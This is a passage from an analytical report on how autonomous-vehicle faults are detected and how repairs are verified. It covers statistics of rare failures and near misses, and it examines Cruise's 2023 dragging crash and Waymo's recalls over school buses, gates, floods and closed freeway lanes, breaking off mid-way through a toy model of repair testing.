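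*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proves that a test with about $1/r$ samples can easily fail to distinguish a car with failure rate $r$ from one that never fails. For example, a fault that occurs once every 10 million miles on average has a 37% chance ($e^{-1}$) of not occurring in a 10-million-mile test.

Demonstrating a very low failure rate takes an enormous number of miles. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) calculates that a target of 7.1 failures per billion miles, with a safety factor of two, requires about 844 million miles without a failure. The required distance increases once failures have occurred. With 43 deaths on record, the classical calculation in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) requires about 5 billion miles to support a claim of 8.7 deaths per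 billion miles, and a more cautious Bayesian method needs 10 to 20 times as many miles as the alternatives.

The rule also applies to repairs. Cruise wrote in its recall filing that with its new software the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. Like Uber's rerun of the Tempe crash, this is evidence about a single event that the engineers already knew about. To show that the fault now occurred less than once in 10 million miles, the fleet would have had to drive 30 million miles without the fault recurring, six times as many as it had ever driven. For one in 100 million, it would have needed 300 million. Showing that one software version is better than another usually takes even more. Cruise put the repair into its supervised test cars but has since ceased operations. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) confirms that none of its software remains on public roads, so nobody will ever know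 whether the repair worked.

These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every event. If they recognise only a share $d$, the chance of finding at least one falls to $1-e^{-drm}$, and the upper bound from the rule of three rises to $3/(dm)$.

| Miles driven | One per 10 million, all recognised | One per 10 million, half recognised | One per 100 million, all recognised | One per 100 million, half recognised |
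|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 39% | 22% | 5% | 2% |
| 30 million | 95% | 78% | 26% | 14% |
| 300 million | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% | 78% |

At a recognition rate of one half, a fleet has to drive twice as far to support the same claim. Reviewers don't know $d$, because they don't know what they have missed. They can estimate it by adding known examples to the queue and counting how many are flagged, though the known examples are likely to be easier to recognize.

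Cruise's records show how $d$ could be low even for a severe event. The software had registered a side impact, and the remote staff had called it a minor collision. An analyst who searched the archive for frontal impacts or serious collisions would have missed the dragging, because the software's label came from the same misjudgement that led to the error, and the staff's label came from a hasty first look.

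### Near misses as a larger sample

If crashes are too rare to learn from, an obvious remedy is to count near misses, events that came close to causing harm but did not. NHTSA's closing summary includes 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians. Five of these were collisions, and three of the five caused injury. (Quinn Emanuel describes the October crash as the first pedestrian injury in Cruise's 5 million miles. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the other injuries came later or outside that total, and NHTSA gives no dates.)

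That makes about one collision for every 220 conflicts. Suppose some error produces 200 near misses for each crash. If the crash occurs once per 10 million miles, the near miss occurs once per 50,000, and 5 million miles of records should contain about 100 of them. If the crash occurs once per 100 million miles, the same records should contain about ten. If reviewers recognised only one in five near misses in this rarer case, they would still have an 86% chance of finding at least one, compared with a 5% chance that the crash had happened in those 5 million miles.

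The gain depends on near misses being related to crashes. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) cites two conditions from earlier work on distracted drivers: near misses and crashes should have similar causes, and places or drivers with more near misses should also have more crashes.

Researchers from Google and several universities tested the second condition for hard braking. They compared braking data from cars running Google's Android Auto with police-reported crashes on about 100,000 stretches of road in California and 65,500 in Virginia. Hard braking appeared on 18 times as many stretches as crashes did. After the team accounted for road type, ramps, lanes and bends, stretches with more hard braking still had higher crash rates in both states. At one California freeway merge with more than 80 crashes in ten years, hard braking was over 70 times as common as on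 the state's average freeway.

The relationship holds in both states but is much stronger in Virginia, where the model's coefficient is 0.23, than in California, where it is 0.02. If the logarithms are natural, twice as much hard braking goes with about 17% more crashes in Virginia and about 1.4% more in California. With so many stretches of road, even an effect as small as California's can be statistically significant. The braking data came from a single recent month and the crash data from a decade, so the comparison can pick up only lasting features, such as a badly designed junction.

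Like any trigger that depends on the car's own reaction, hard braking also misses hazards that the software never recognized, which makes it less useful for finding software faults. A monitor of hard braking would have ranked Uber's fatal trip among the calm trips.

### From near misses to a crash rate

A better measure for this purpose is time to collision, the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing. Analysts can calculate it from recorded positions whether or not the car reacted. They can also use it to estimate how often collisions would occur, using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that extrapolates from the most extreme values on record to more extreme ones.

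The analyst divides the records into blocks, say of one hour, and keeps the shortest time to collision from each. Call its negative $X$, so that $X$ rises as the situation gets more dangerous and a crash means $X=0$. A standard curve for such extremes then gives the chance of a crash in one block as

$$P(X\ge 0)=1-\exp\left\{-\left[1+\xi\left(\frac{0-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\},$$

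where $\mu$ locates the typical worst moment, $\sigma$ measures the spread, and $\xi$ sets how quickly the tail of the curve dies away.

Recent studies have applied this to driverless cars' sensor data. The review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes work by Anis and colleagues that used such data to estimate crash risk roughly minute by minute on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) extends the approach to the crash risk of a whole road corridor. These methods can estimate a road's crash risk long before it has had enough crashes to calculate the risk directly.

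The figure is very sensitive to $\xi$, however. With invented but plausible values of $\mu=-2$ seconds and $\sigma=0.3$ seconds, the formula gives one crash in 166 hours when $\xi=0.1$, one in about 790 when $\xi=0$ (where the formula takes a limiting form), and one in 59,000 when $\xi=-0.1$. At $\xi=-0.2$ the curve ends before it reaches zero, so a crash is impossible. A hundred hours of records could easily leave the first three values of $\xi$ plausible, because their curves differ mostly where there are no data.

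*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) makes this criticism more generally, saying that the method rests on strong assumptions about the tail that are hard to verify. It adds that a time to collision between about 1 and 2.5 seconds has no agreed meaning, since countless such moments end safely. It concludes that near-miss measures are reliable for ranking risks but not for estimating their size. A ranking is often enough for an audit, because reviewers mainly need to know which recordings to watch first, but it would not have told Cruise whether its fault recurred every 10 million miles or every 100 million.

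### Precursors with a different cause

The San Francisco crash involved at least two errors, and near misses could have exposed only one of them. In that one, the car sped up towards a pedestrian in its lane because its software predicted with high confidence that she would move on. On ordinary trips, the same error could make a car pass uncomfortably close behind someone on a crossing. NHTSA opened its investigation into this kind of behaviour after two crash reports and two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. Reviewing the 1,113 conflicts would be a sensible way to study it.

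However, those conflicts that ended without contact could not have shown the cause of the dragging, because the faulty software acted only after a collision. A fleet could halve its near misses with pedestrians and still drag the next person it ran over. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* had already warned that the link between near-accidents and accidents probably does not hold in the hard, rare cases.

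An earlier Cruise crash raises a similar doubt. After one of its cars ran into an articulated bus in 2023, Cruise wrote that its cars encountered such buses every day and had never caused a collision of that kind. It corrected the software within two days, then looked for past instances of the fault and for ways to identify it sooner. This was the right kind of retrospective audit, but it began after a crash and looked for the fault that had caused that crash.

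The dragging did have less obvious precursors. It required both a misjudged impact and a wrong lane edge on the map, and either error could occur alone without hurting anybody. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the software misjudges the side of impact in one collision in 20 and the map is wrong at one stopping place in 50. If the errors are independent, they occur together in one collision in 1,000. A review of 100 minor collisions would have only about a 10% chance of including one with both errors, but it should find about five in which the software misjudged the side.

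A reviewer could find these errors just by watching each collision and comparing the side that was hit with the side the software registered. Even scraped bumpers and knocked-over cones could reveal the problem, provided the software got them wrong for the same reason. Koopman recounts that Cruise staff later dismissed the idea that the car should have tracked a pedestrian through such a crash, calling it an "insane hypothetical". But a reviewer can check which side of a car hit a traffic cone without having to imagine that crash.

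## Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Cruise had only one dragging in San Francisco to use in estimating how often it would happen again, but there were enough Waymo cases to count and to compare one version of the software with the next. Waymo reports no collisions, so a review of crashes alone would have missed these errors.

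An American school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm while children get on or off. According to Education Week (2026), every state requires drivers in both directions to stop for it on a two-lane road without a median, though the rules for wider roads vary. People break these laws an estimated 42 million times a year.

### How a change in prediction set the cars moving

Waymo gave its account of the fault in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, so a car would move if its software determined that it was blocking one. Earlier versions of the software also had this feature, but Waymo says it did not cause the problem in those versions.

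The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. From then on, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped or was slowing for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

Waymo doesn't say whether the new predictions were worse than the old ones. They may even have been better. A bus driver who has stopped for children does intend to move off soon, and a car could predict that correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about whether to get out of the way. An engineer who scored the new predictions only on how well they matched other vehicles' movements would then have had no reason to reject them. (The filing doesn't mention simulated training.)

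### What Waymo knew and what outsiders knew

| Date in 2025 | At Waymo | Outside Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| May | | Atlanta's schools start their count of violations here |
| 19–20 August | Waymo releases the faulty software | Austin's school year begins, and with it the district's count |
| Mid-September | The release reaches most of the fleet | |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then drives on; field monitoring finds the event | A phone video shows a car driving round a bus in Atlanta |
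| October | Engineers look into a rise in such events and identify the fault | Austin's school district finds 12 violations on its bus cameras |
| 17 October | | NHTSA opens an investigation, PE25013 |
| 29 October | | Austin's school district asks Waymo to fix the problem |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides to send out a hotfix | |
| 5 November | Installation begins | |
| 17 November | Every affected car has the hotfix | |
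| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, for 3,067 vehicles | |

The first known event was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the fault sometime in October, between 9 and 38 days later. Waymo decided to send out a hotfix, a correction released outside the normal schedule, 38 days after the first event, and had it on every car after 56 days. Waymo links 12 citations to the fault, all for events between 25 September and 14 November.

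Field monitoring caught an event for which nobody had issued a ticket, but Waymo realized only later that it was the first known example of the fault. The delay is understandable, because one car that slows for a bus and then passes it looks like an isolated lapse until similar cases appear.

It is hard to say how much credit monitoring deserves. The phone video from Atlanta had gone viral, and NHTSA had been in touch with Waymo about it before opening its investigation. Austin's letter arrived the day before the hotfix decision. Waymo's filing mentions neither the video nor the letter and gives no exact date for the engineers' discovery, so they may have found the fault before the outside pressure began or because of it.

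NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the Atlanta car coming out of a side street, stopping, and then steering around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off. Waymo told reporters that the bus was blocking a driveway and that its lights and stop sign weren't visible, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Waymo's first known event was on the same day, but in that one the car "slowed to 5 mph" and then proceeded. These could be two events or two descriptions of one. If they are one event, Waymo's monitoring found something that people online also found.

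Austin was also slow to detect the problem. Cameras on its school buses had been recording Waymo's cars since the start of term, and the district had been posting tickets to the company. But no bus driver had reported a problem, and officials reviewed the footage only after the news from Atlanta prompted them to, as FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports. The district had sent out more than 6,700 tickets that autumn. A handful addressed to one company would be easy to overlook among so many, even though they amounted to repeat offences by a single driver.

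### Why the counts differ

| Count | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25 September to 14 November 2025 | Citations that Waymo links to the recalled fault |
| 19 | 19 August to 14 November 2025 | Violations on Austin's bus cameras |
| 6 | May to 11 November 2025 | Violations reported by Atlanta's schools |
| 23 or 24 | August 2025 to January 2026 | Austin's later total |
| 9 | May 2025 to January 2026 | Atlanta's later total |

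By mid-November the two cities had counted 25 violations, and Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault. (These are not the 12 violations that Austin had found by October.) Waymo either attributed the other violations, at least 13, to something else or hadn't linked them to the fault. Some of them can't have come from the August release, because Atlanta's count begins in May, three months before it, and Austin's begins with the school year, when hardly any cars could have had the new software. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* gives the start of the period covered by the 19 videos as 19 August, the first day of term, but doesn't give the date of each video.

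The videos also suggest more than one cause. The recall covers cars that stopped or were stopping and then went again. Some of the Austin cars did that, but others passed the bus's first stop arm and halted abruptly beside the bus, before the second arm, and some didn't stop. A car that never slows down for a bus is probably not driving on to get out of its way. In Atlanta, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that at least three cars crossed a double yellow line to get around a bus.

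Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks whether the errors were old or new and finds either answer uncomfortable. If they were old, Waymo had missed them or left them alone until the public noticed. If they were new, Waymo's validation had failed to catch them, and the miles driven on earlier software were little evidence of how the new software would behave. The dates suggest that some errors were old and some were new. Waymo's engineers were looking into "increased rates" of passing school buses, which implies that the earlier rate wasn't zero, and the August release then added a new cause. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, none of them on the August release.

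### How a rise in the event rate exposes a faulty release

Travis Pickford, assistant chief of Austin's school police, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". Waymo's cars change their behavior when the company installs new software, which reaches the whole fleet within weeks. A fault in the new software therefore spreads to every car, but it is also easier to find, because a company can compare how often something happens under one release and the next.

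Let $r$ be the old rate of wrong passes per encounter with a stopped school bus, and $n$ the number of encounters so far under the new release. If nothing has changed, the company should expect $\lambda = rn$ wrong passes. The chance of seeing $k$ or more is then

$$P(X\ge k)=1-\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{j}}{j!}.$$

In an invented example, cars on the old release wrongly passed 20 stopped school buses in 100,000 encounters. Cars on the new release have had 10,000 encounters. At the old rate, the company would expect 2 wrong passes, but it finds 7. Chance alone would produce 7 or more only about 0.5% of the time, so the company has good reason to suspect the new release.

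The calculation treats the old rate as known, but the rate of a rare error often isn't. Suppose the 2 was a count from an equally long stretch on the old release. There would then be nine events in two equal stretches. If each event was equally likely to fall in either stretch, seven or more would fall in the later one 9% of the time, so the seven events would justify a closer look but little more.

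A company that tracks 200 kinds of error could also expect about one alarm as strong as the 0.5% one with each release, even if every release were harmless. So people have to watch the recordings before anyone blames the software. In this case, that might have been quick. If the car's log included its reason for moving, the entry "I am blocking the bus" beside images of a bus with its stop arm out would expose the fault without statistics.

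Waymo also has to count wrong passes per encounter with a stopped school bus to judge its new software, which came out a day after Austin's schools opened. The weekly number of wrong passes would have risen in late August under any software, because there are few school buses to pass in July. Dividing by miles doesn't correct for this, since a car can drive just as far in July.

Comparing old and new software in the same weeks avoids the problem. A release usually spreads through a fleet in stages, so both versions drive the same streets for a while. Suppose updated cars account for a quarter of the encounters but six of the eight wrong passes (these numbers are also invented). If the update made no difference, the chance of six or more would be about 0.4%, and the company can calculate this without earlier records. Waymo's August release took until mid-September to reach most of its cars,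 so the company could have made such a comparison. It would have found nothing, though, because the first wrong pass it knows of came after that.

Tests before the release might have missed the fault. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, wrote in January 2026 that its cars navigate "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". If that means 3,000, and if the faulty software wrongly passed three buses a week, it failed once in 1,000 encounters. A test of 300 typical encounters would then have missed the fault 74% of the time. Testers could have done much better by choosing encounters in which the car seems to be in the bus's way, but they would have had to think of that situation beforehand.

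### Cameras that belong to somebody else

Cameras on Austin's school buses record any vehicle that passes while the stop arm is out, whether or not the vehicle's own software detected an error. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that all 519 of the district's buses have these cameras. Waymo has no say in which recordings are kept.

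Checking against independent records is also a better way for a company to estimate what share of events its reviewers recognise than adding known examples to their queue. Suppose bus cameras record 20 wrong passes, and the company's monitoring had already flagged 15 of them before the tickets arrived. The monitoring therefore catches about 75% of such events. If it has flagged 45 across the whole city, including some around buses without cameras, the true total is probably about $45/0.75=60$. This estimate is much better than treating the 45 as complete, but it assumes that the monitoring works equally well around buses with and without cameras. Because it relies on only 20 camera events, its 95% range is also wide, from about 49 to 88.

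NHTSA asked Waymo for the data needed to make such an estimate. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, the agency asked how Waymo had first learned of each incident and how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. It also asked about simulations, tests and the role remote staff had played.

Bus camera records are also incomplete. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) notes that not every school system uses the cameras and that there could well be more cases around Atlanta. Neighbouring DeKalb County had no reports of Waymo's cars passing its buses, and Los Angeles had no documented cases, but without knowing how many of their buses carry cameras, it's hard to tell whether the cars stopped properly or violations went unrecorded. Bus cameras also can't show why a car moved, so it took Waymo's logs to connect any of these violations to a feature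 for keeping out of the way.

### The repair and the violations that followed

After the hotfix, cars no longer prioritize moving out of another vehicle's way over staying put for a school bus. Waymo wrote that it installed the software "following successful validation" and that the release also included other improvements around school buses. It didn't describe the validation or say whether the old software had failed the same tests.

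Austin's school district (Austin ISD) soon concluded that the hotfix had failed. Its lawyers wrote in a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that five of the 19 violations had come after Waymo's assurance on 5 November that software updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the hotfix, because the last of the 19 took place on 14 November and the hotfix didn't reach every car until the 17th. Some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software. The five violations do show that Waymo reassured the district too early.

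Later cases are harder to excuse. On 1 December a car passed a bus that had been standing with its lights flashing for nearly a minute while students got on, according to a letter from the school police quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. Early in December the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes and a car park for four hours, and Waymo brought two cars to collect data on the buses' light patterns. The district's transport director said "another two or three violations" followed. On 19 December a car drove through an oncoming lane while a child was about to cross to a waiting bus.

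The December recall contained no new software. It gave formal notice of a hotfix that Waymo had finished installing more than three weeks before filing. Many reports treat the recall as a second failed repair. Koopman counts two failed fixes without listing them, but the recall filing describes only one.

In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman quotes a statement in which Waymo said it had seen "material improvement" since the update. The Austin school district recorded about 1.5 violations a week up to mid-November, then another four or five by mid-January, depending on whose total is right. That second period had roughly five weeks of school, excluding holidays, so the old rate would have produced about eight violations. Even if the rate hadn't changed, there would be about a one in five chance of seeing five or fewer, so the rate may have fallen, but there is too little data to be sure.

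The district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, but its cars kept driving during those hours. On 24 November, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether Waymo had stopped, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo decided on the recall on 2 December. It wouldn't suspend service because it believed the fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars or kept them away from buses, whose positions are available online.

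Waymo defended itself partly by saying that its cars do better around school buses than people do. Koopman roughly estimates that they did perhaps ten times worse. Neither has published figures detailed enough to check. Austin's tickets allow a partial test. Waymo received about 19 of some 6,700, or one in 350, so its cars did worse than the average driver if they made up less than one in 350 of the vehicles that met the district's stopped buses, but nobody seems to have counted how many of those vehicles were Waymo's.

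### A wrong answer from a remote worker

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the best-documented case after the repair, which took place in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. A bus with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out had stopped to pick up students on an undivided road with two through lanes each way. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop.

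Three other drivers then passed the bus. The car sent a remote assistance worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth driver went by. The worker, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove on past the extended stop arms. A driver behind it did the same, making six vehicles in all.

The recalled fault doesn't seem to have contributed to this violation. The car stopped, stayed stopped and asked for help, and it moved because a person gave it the wrong answer. This could have happened even if Waymo had fully repaired its August mistake. School districts and regulators count cars that pass stopped buses, whatever the cause, while the hotfix removes only one cause. A falling count is some evidence that the hotfix worked, but if the count stays above zero, someone has to sort the cases by cause before concluding that it failed.

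Trouble recognising the signals may be another cause, since the car had to ask whether the bus's signals were active. The December session with the seven buses suggests that Waymo was working on this problem. Changing the rule about blocking other vehicles would not help with it.

The wrong answer may also have left a false label in Waymo's records. If Waymo searched its archive for cars that had passed a bus with active signals, and relied on the remote worker's answer to determine whether the signals were active, it would miss this event, which the bus's cameras recorded. A company could guard against such mistakes by having a second person, with more time, answer a sample of the same questions.

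The NTSB, which can recommend changes but not order them, had opened its inquiry on 23 January. It covers this case, a second one two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route, and the similar Austin incidents. The board hadn't named a probable cause when it published its account in March.

### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the recall had fixed the problem. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the opening document, where NHTSA refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and says "a majority" of those it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the hotfix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*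 (2026) reports that NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA could then demand a new or wider recall, but it hasn't found that the hotfix failed.

Most of the incidents could have come after the repair even if it greatly reduced their rate. The faulty release was on most of the fleet for about two months before the hotfix was complete, while NHTSA's investigation went on for almost a year afterwards. Suppose there were 15 incidents in the 13 weeks before the repair was complete and 25 in the 50 weeks after it. More than 60% would have come after the repair, even though the weekly rate fell by more than half. Publicity probably also led people to report more of what they saw. NHTSA's count may include events that have little to do with the recalled fault, because its request to Waymo covered passing a bus that was only starting to extend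 its stop arm.

Readers can't work out any of this from the public document, because NHTSA has kept both the total and the number reported by Waymo confidential. The only figure it gives is eight citations from Austin's school district. That is far fewer than the district's own total, and the document doesn't explain the difference.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had "received no citations since March". *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports the same claim and adds that the query covers nearly three quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns. If the claim is right and Austin's cameras and ticketing continued as before, it is much stronger evidence than anything Waymo could offer in January. There were roughly 20 weeks of school between the end of March and early November. At the old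 rate of 1.5 violations a week, Austin alone should have recorded about 30, so luck can't plausibly explain a run of none. By the rule of three, the rate would now be below 0.15 a week with 95% confidence, a tenth of what it was.

But a citation needs a camera or a police officer, and Waymo's first known event did not lead to one. Its claim is therefore most informative about Austin, where every bus has a camera, and much less informative about cities where nobody is recording. The claim also doesn't show which change made the difference. Waymo may have improved how its cars recognise the signals, retrained its remote staff or kept its cars away from buses, and only some of those changes would still work in a new city with different buses. Comparing the encounter counts that NHTSA requested in December 2025 for the months before and after each change would do much to show which ones worked.

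## Waymo cars that hit gates and entered floods and closed freeways

Waymo corrected the main school-bus fault within weeks of finding it, but it did not fix other errors in its driverless cars as quickly. The cars were still hitting chains and gates seven months after the company knew about the problem. When one car kept driving towards floodwater, Waymo had no fix ready, so that same day it limited where the fleet could go. After Waymo changed how its cars handle closed freeway lanes, they drove into closed lanes again.

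### Chains and gates

On 13 May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo's cars, citing collisions with stationary and nearly stationary objects. Ten days later it asked the company about seven collisions with chains or gates between 4 December 2022 and 25 April 2024. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo writes that its own safety processes had already identified such barriers as "an area for improvement" and that engineers were working on software updates when the investigation began. Waymo later told NHTSA about nine more collisions between 28 February and 11 December 2024. None of the 16 collisions injured anyone.

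Waymo released the software it counts as the repair on 7 November 2024 and had it on every car by 26 December. In May 2025 it recalled the older software to meet its reporting obligations, although none of the 1,212 affected cars was still running it.

Waymo doesn't say when it first recognised the weakness, so outsiders can't tell how much of the two years between the first cited collision and the complete repair was spent detecting the problem and how much was spent fixing it. The repair took seven and a half months if counted from the start of NHTSA's investigation, longer if Waymo recognised the problem earlier, and perhaps two years if engineers understood the first collision. A better review of the recordings could have shortened only the time before recognition. After that, the speed of the repair depended on how hard the problem was and how much priority Waymo gave it.

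A repair like this can be slow for good reasons. A chain across a driveway is thin, and software that brakes for every thin line will also brake for harmless things. Waymo says only that the problem was in how the cars detected or responded to the barriers, which could cover several faults. But most gates stay where they are, so Waymo could have marked the known ones on its maps and kept the cars away from them until the repair was ready. It doesn't mention doing this.

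The repair is also hard to evaluate. Waymo says the repair "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions but gives no rate before or after. The last listed collision happened while Waymo was still rolling out the new software to its fleet, and the company doesn't say which version that car had.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that the car might not be able to cross, and the car slowed but didn't stop. On the same day Waymo barred its cars from faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding, using weather-related controls and map changes. Four days later its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles.

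The car had recognised the hazard and then responded badly to it, and errors of that kind are easy to look for. An engineer could search the archive for every trip on which a car detected possibly impassable water and kept going. Waymo describes only the one event and doesn't say whether it made such a search. The recalled systems go back to March 2022, so the faulty response may have been in the software for as long as four years before a flood on a fast road exposed it. (The simulated flood that Waymo has written about was in a cul-de-sac, where this fault on faster roads would not have come up.)

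The new limits did not change the car's behaviour, so if a water main burst on a dry day, a Waymo car could still slow down and drive into the water. Waymo called the limits an interim remedy and said it was developing a final one. On 11 May, NHTSA (2026) replied that the company still had to describe the final remedy in an amended report.

### Closed freeway lanes, twice in one year

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* (2026). The earliest cases Waymo has listed of its cars entering closed freeways happened five months later.

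| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, five of them on the 19th |
| 20 April | Waymo starts to review these events, and restricts freeway driving until it has new operational measures in place |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
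| 8 June | Waymo decides on recall 26E035, for 3,871 vehicles |
| 16–29 June | Waymo installs new software, and freeway driving resumes from 25 June |
| 1 October – 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software again |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes closed for construction |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
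| 17 November | News breaks that Waymo has halted freeway rides nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files recall 26E086, for 4,488 vehicles |

A passenger in one of the Bay Area cars told The Washington Times (2026) that it "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge". Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo doesn't say how many of the seven cars made each mistake.

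In the first version of that filing, dated 17 June, Waymo promised unspecified software improvements and said it would update the document once it had deployed a remedy. In the amended version, which it sent to NHTSA on 2 July, Waymo reported that it had begun installing the new software on 16 June, a day before the date on the first version. The software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car down whenever it might already be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and let remote staff do more for a car that had entered one.

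The second recall filing, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), covers the autumn events. The update of 6 November was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) dates the three later entries into closures to 9 November, but *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. These are probably the same three cars. If they entered on 5 November, they are no evidence against the update, which hadn't happened yet. The later date is more likely, because Rivers took it from the recall documents and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), published on 17 November, places the Route 101 entries in the week before.

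California's DMV told KQED that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". Besides the Route 101 entries, it cited a car that appeared to try to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. The ban will last until Waymo shows the department that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo then also stopped freeway rides in the other states. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas that had them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

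On 30 November, according to Rivers, Waymo was still working on a final fix and had suspended its freeway service as an interim remedy. The cars continue to carry passengers on city streets, and Waymo still tests on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

### Whether the autumn entries had the same cause

Waymo's descriptions of the two defects overlap. In June it blamed wrong priorities, missed construction zones, or both. The wording Wilkins quotes in November is "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. Both accounts are close to descriptions of what the cars did, and either could fit quite different faults.

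Even the spring entries probably had more than one cause. In Phoenix the cars missed signs on the ramps to planned closures, so an up-to-date list of closures could have kept them out without better recognition. In the Bay Area the cars drove between the cones. Some may have recognised the closure but treated another hazard as more pressing. Waymo responded to the Phoenix events with operational measures, but a month later seven cars still entered closed lanes in California.

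At least three explanations could account for what happened in the autumn. The June repair may have been incomplete from the start. The closures that the cars met in October may have differed in some important way from those in spring. Or a later release may have introduced a new fault, as the August 2025 release did around school buses. The generation of the driving system may also matter. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026) reports that the June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system. The November recall also covers the sixth generation.

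Waymo could narrow down the cause by replaying the autumn recordings with both the June and October software. If the June version also heads into the closed lanes, the repair never covered such closures. If only the October version does, a change Waymo made in between caused the error. The logs should also show whether each car detected the cones. Waymo has not published a comparison of the two versions. Both descriptions mention trouble with recognition, so an incomplete repair of that part seems the most likely cause, but this is only a guess.

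The DMV didn't need to know the cause, because a car that drives through cones puts road workers in the same danger whatever the software fault. Its spokesperson said that the November incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after the May ones.

### How a repair can pass its tests and still fail

Passing a test built from known events is weak evidence that software will handle variants of them, as it was in Uber's rerun of the Tempe crash. Repaired software may still fail at the next freeway closure if the cones are further apart or a lorry hides half of them.

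A toy version of the car's decision shows how this can happen. (Waymo hasn't published its real rules, and the numbers are invented.) Let $h$ be the cost that the software assigns to staying in its lane, where a truck is merging too closely. Let $c$ be the cost of driving in a closed lane, and $q$ the probability, in the software's estimate, that the neighbouring lane is closed. The car moves over when

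$$q\,c < h.$$

If $c=5$ and $h=6$, the car enters the closed lane even when it is certain about the closure, because $5<6$. The fault is in its priorities, so the engineers double $c$ to 10. In the recorded events the cones were easy to see and $q$ was close to 1, so the car now compares about 10 with 6 and stays out, and the repair passes.

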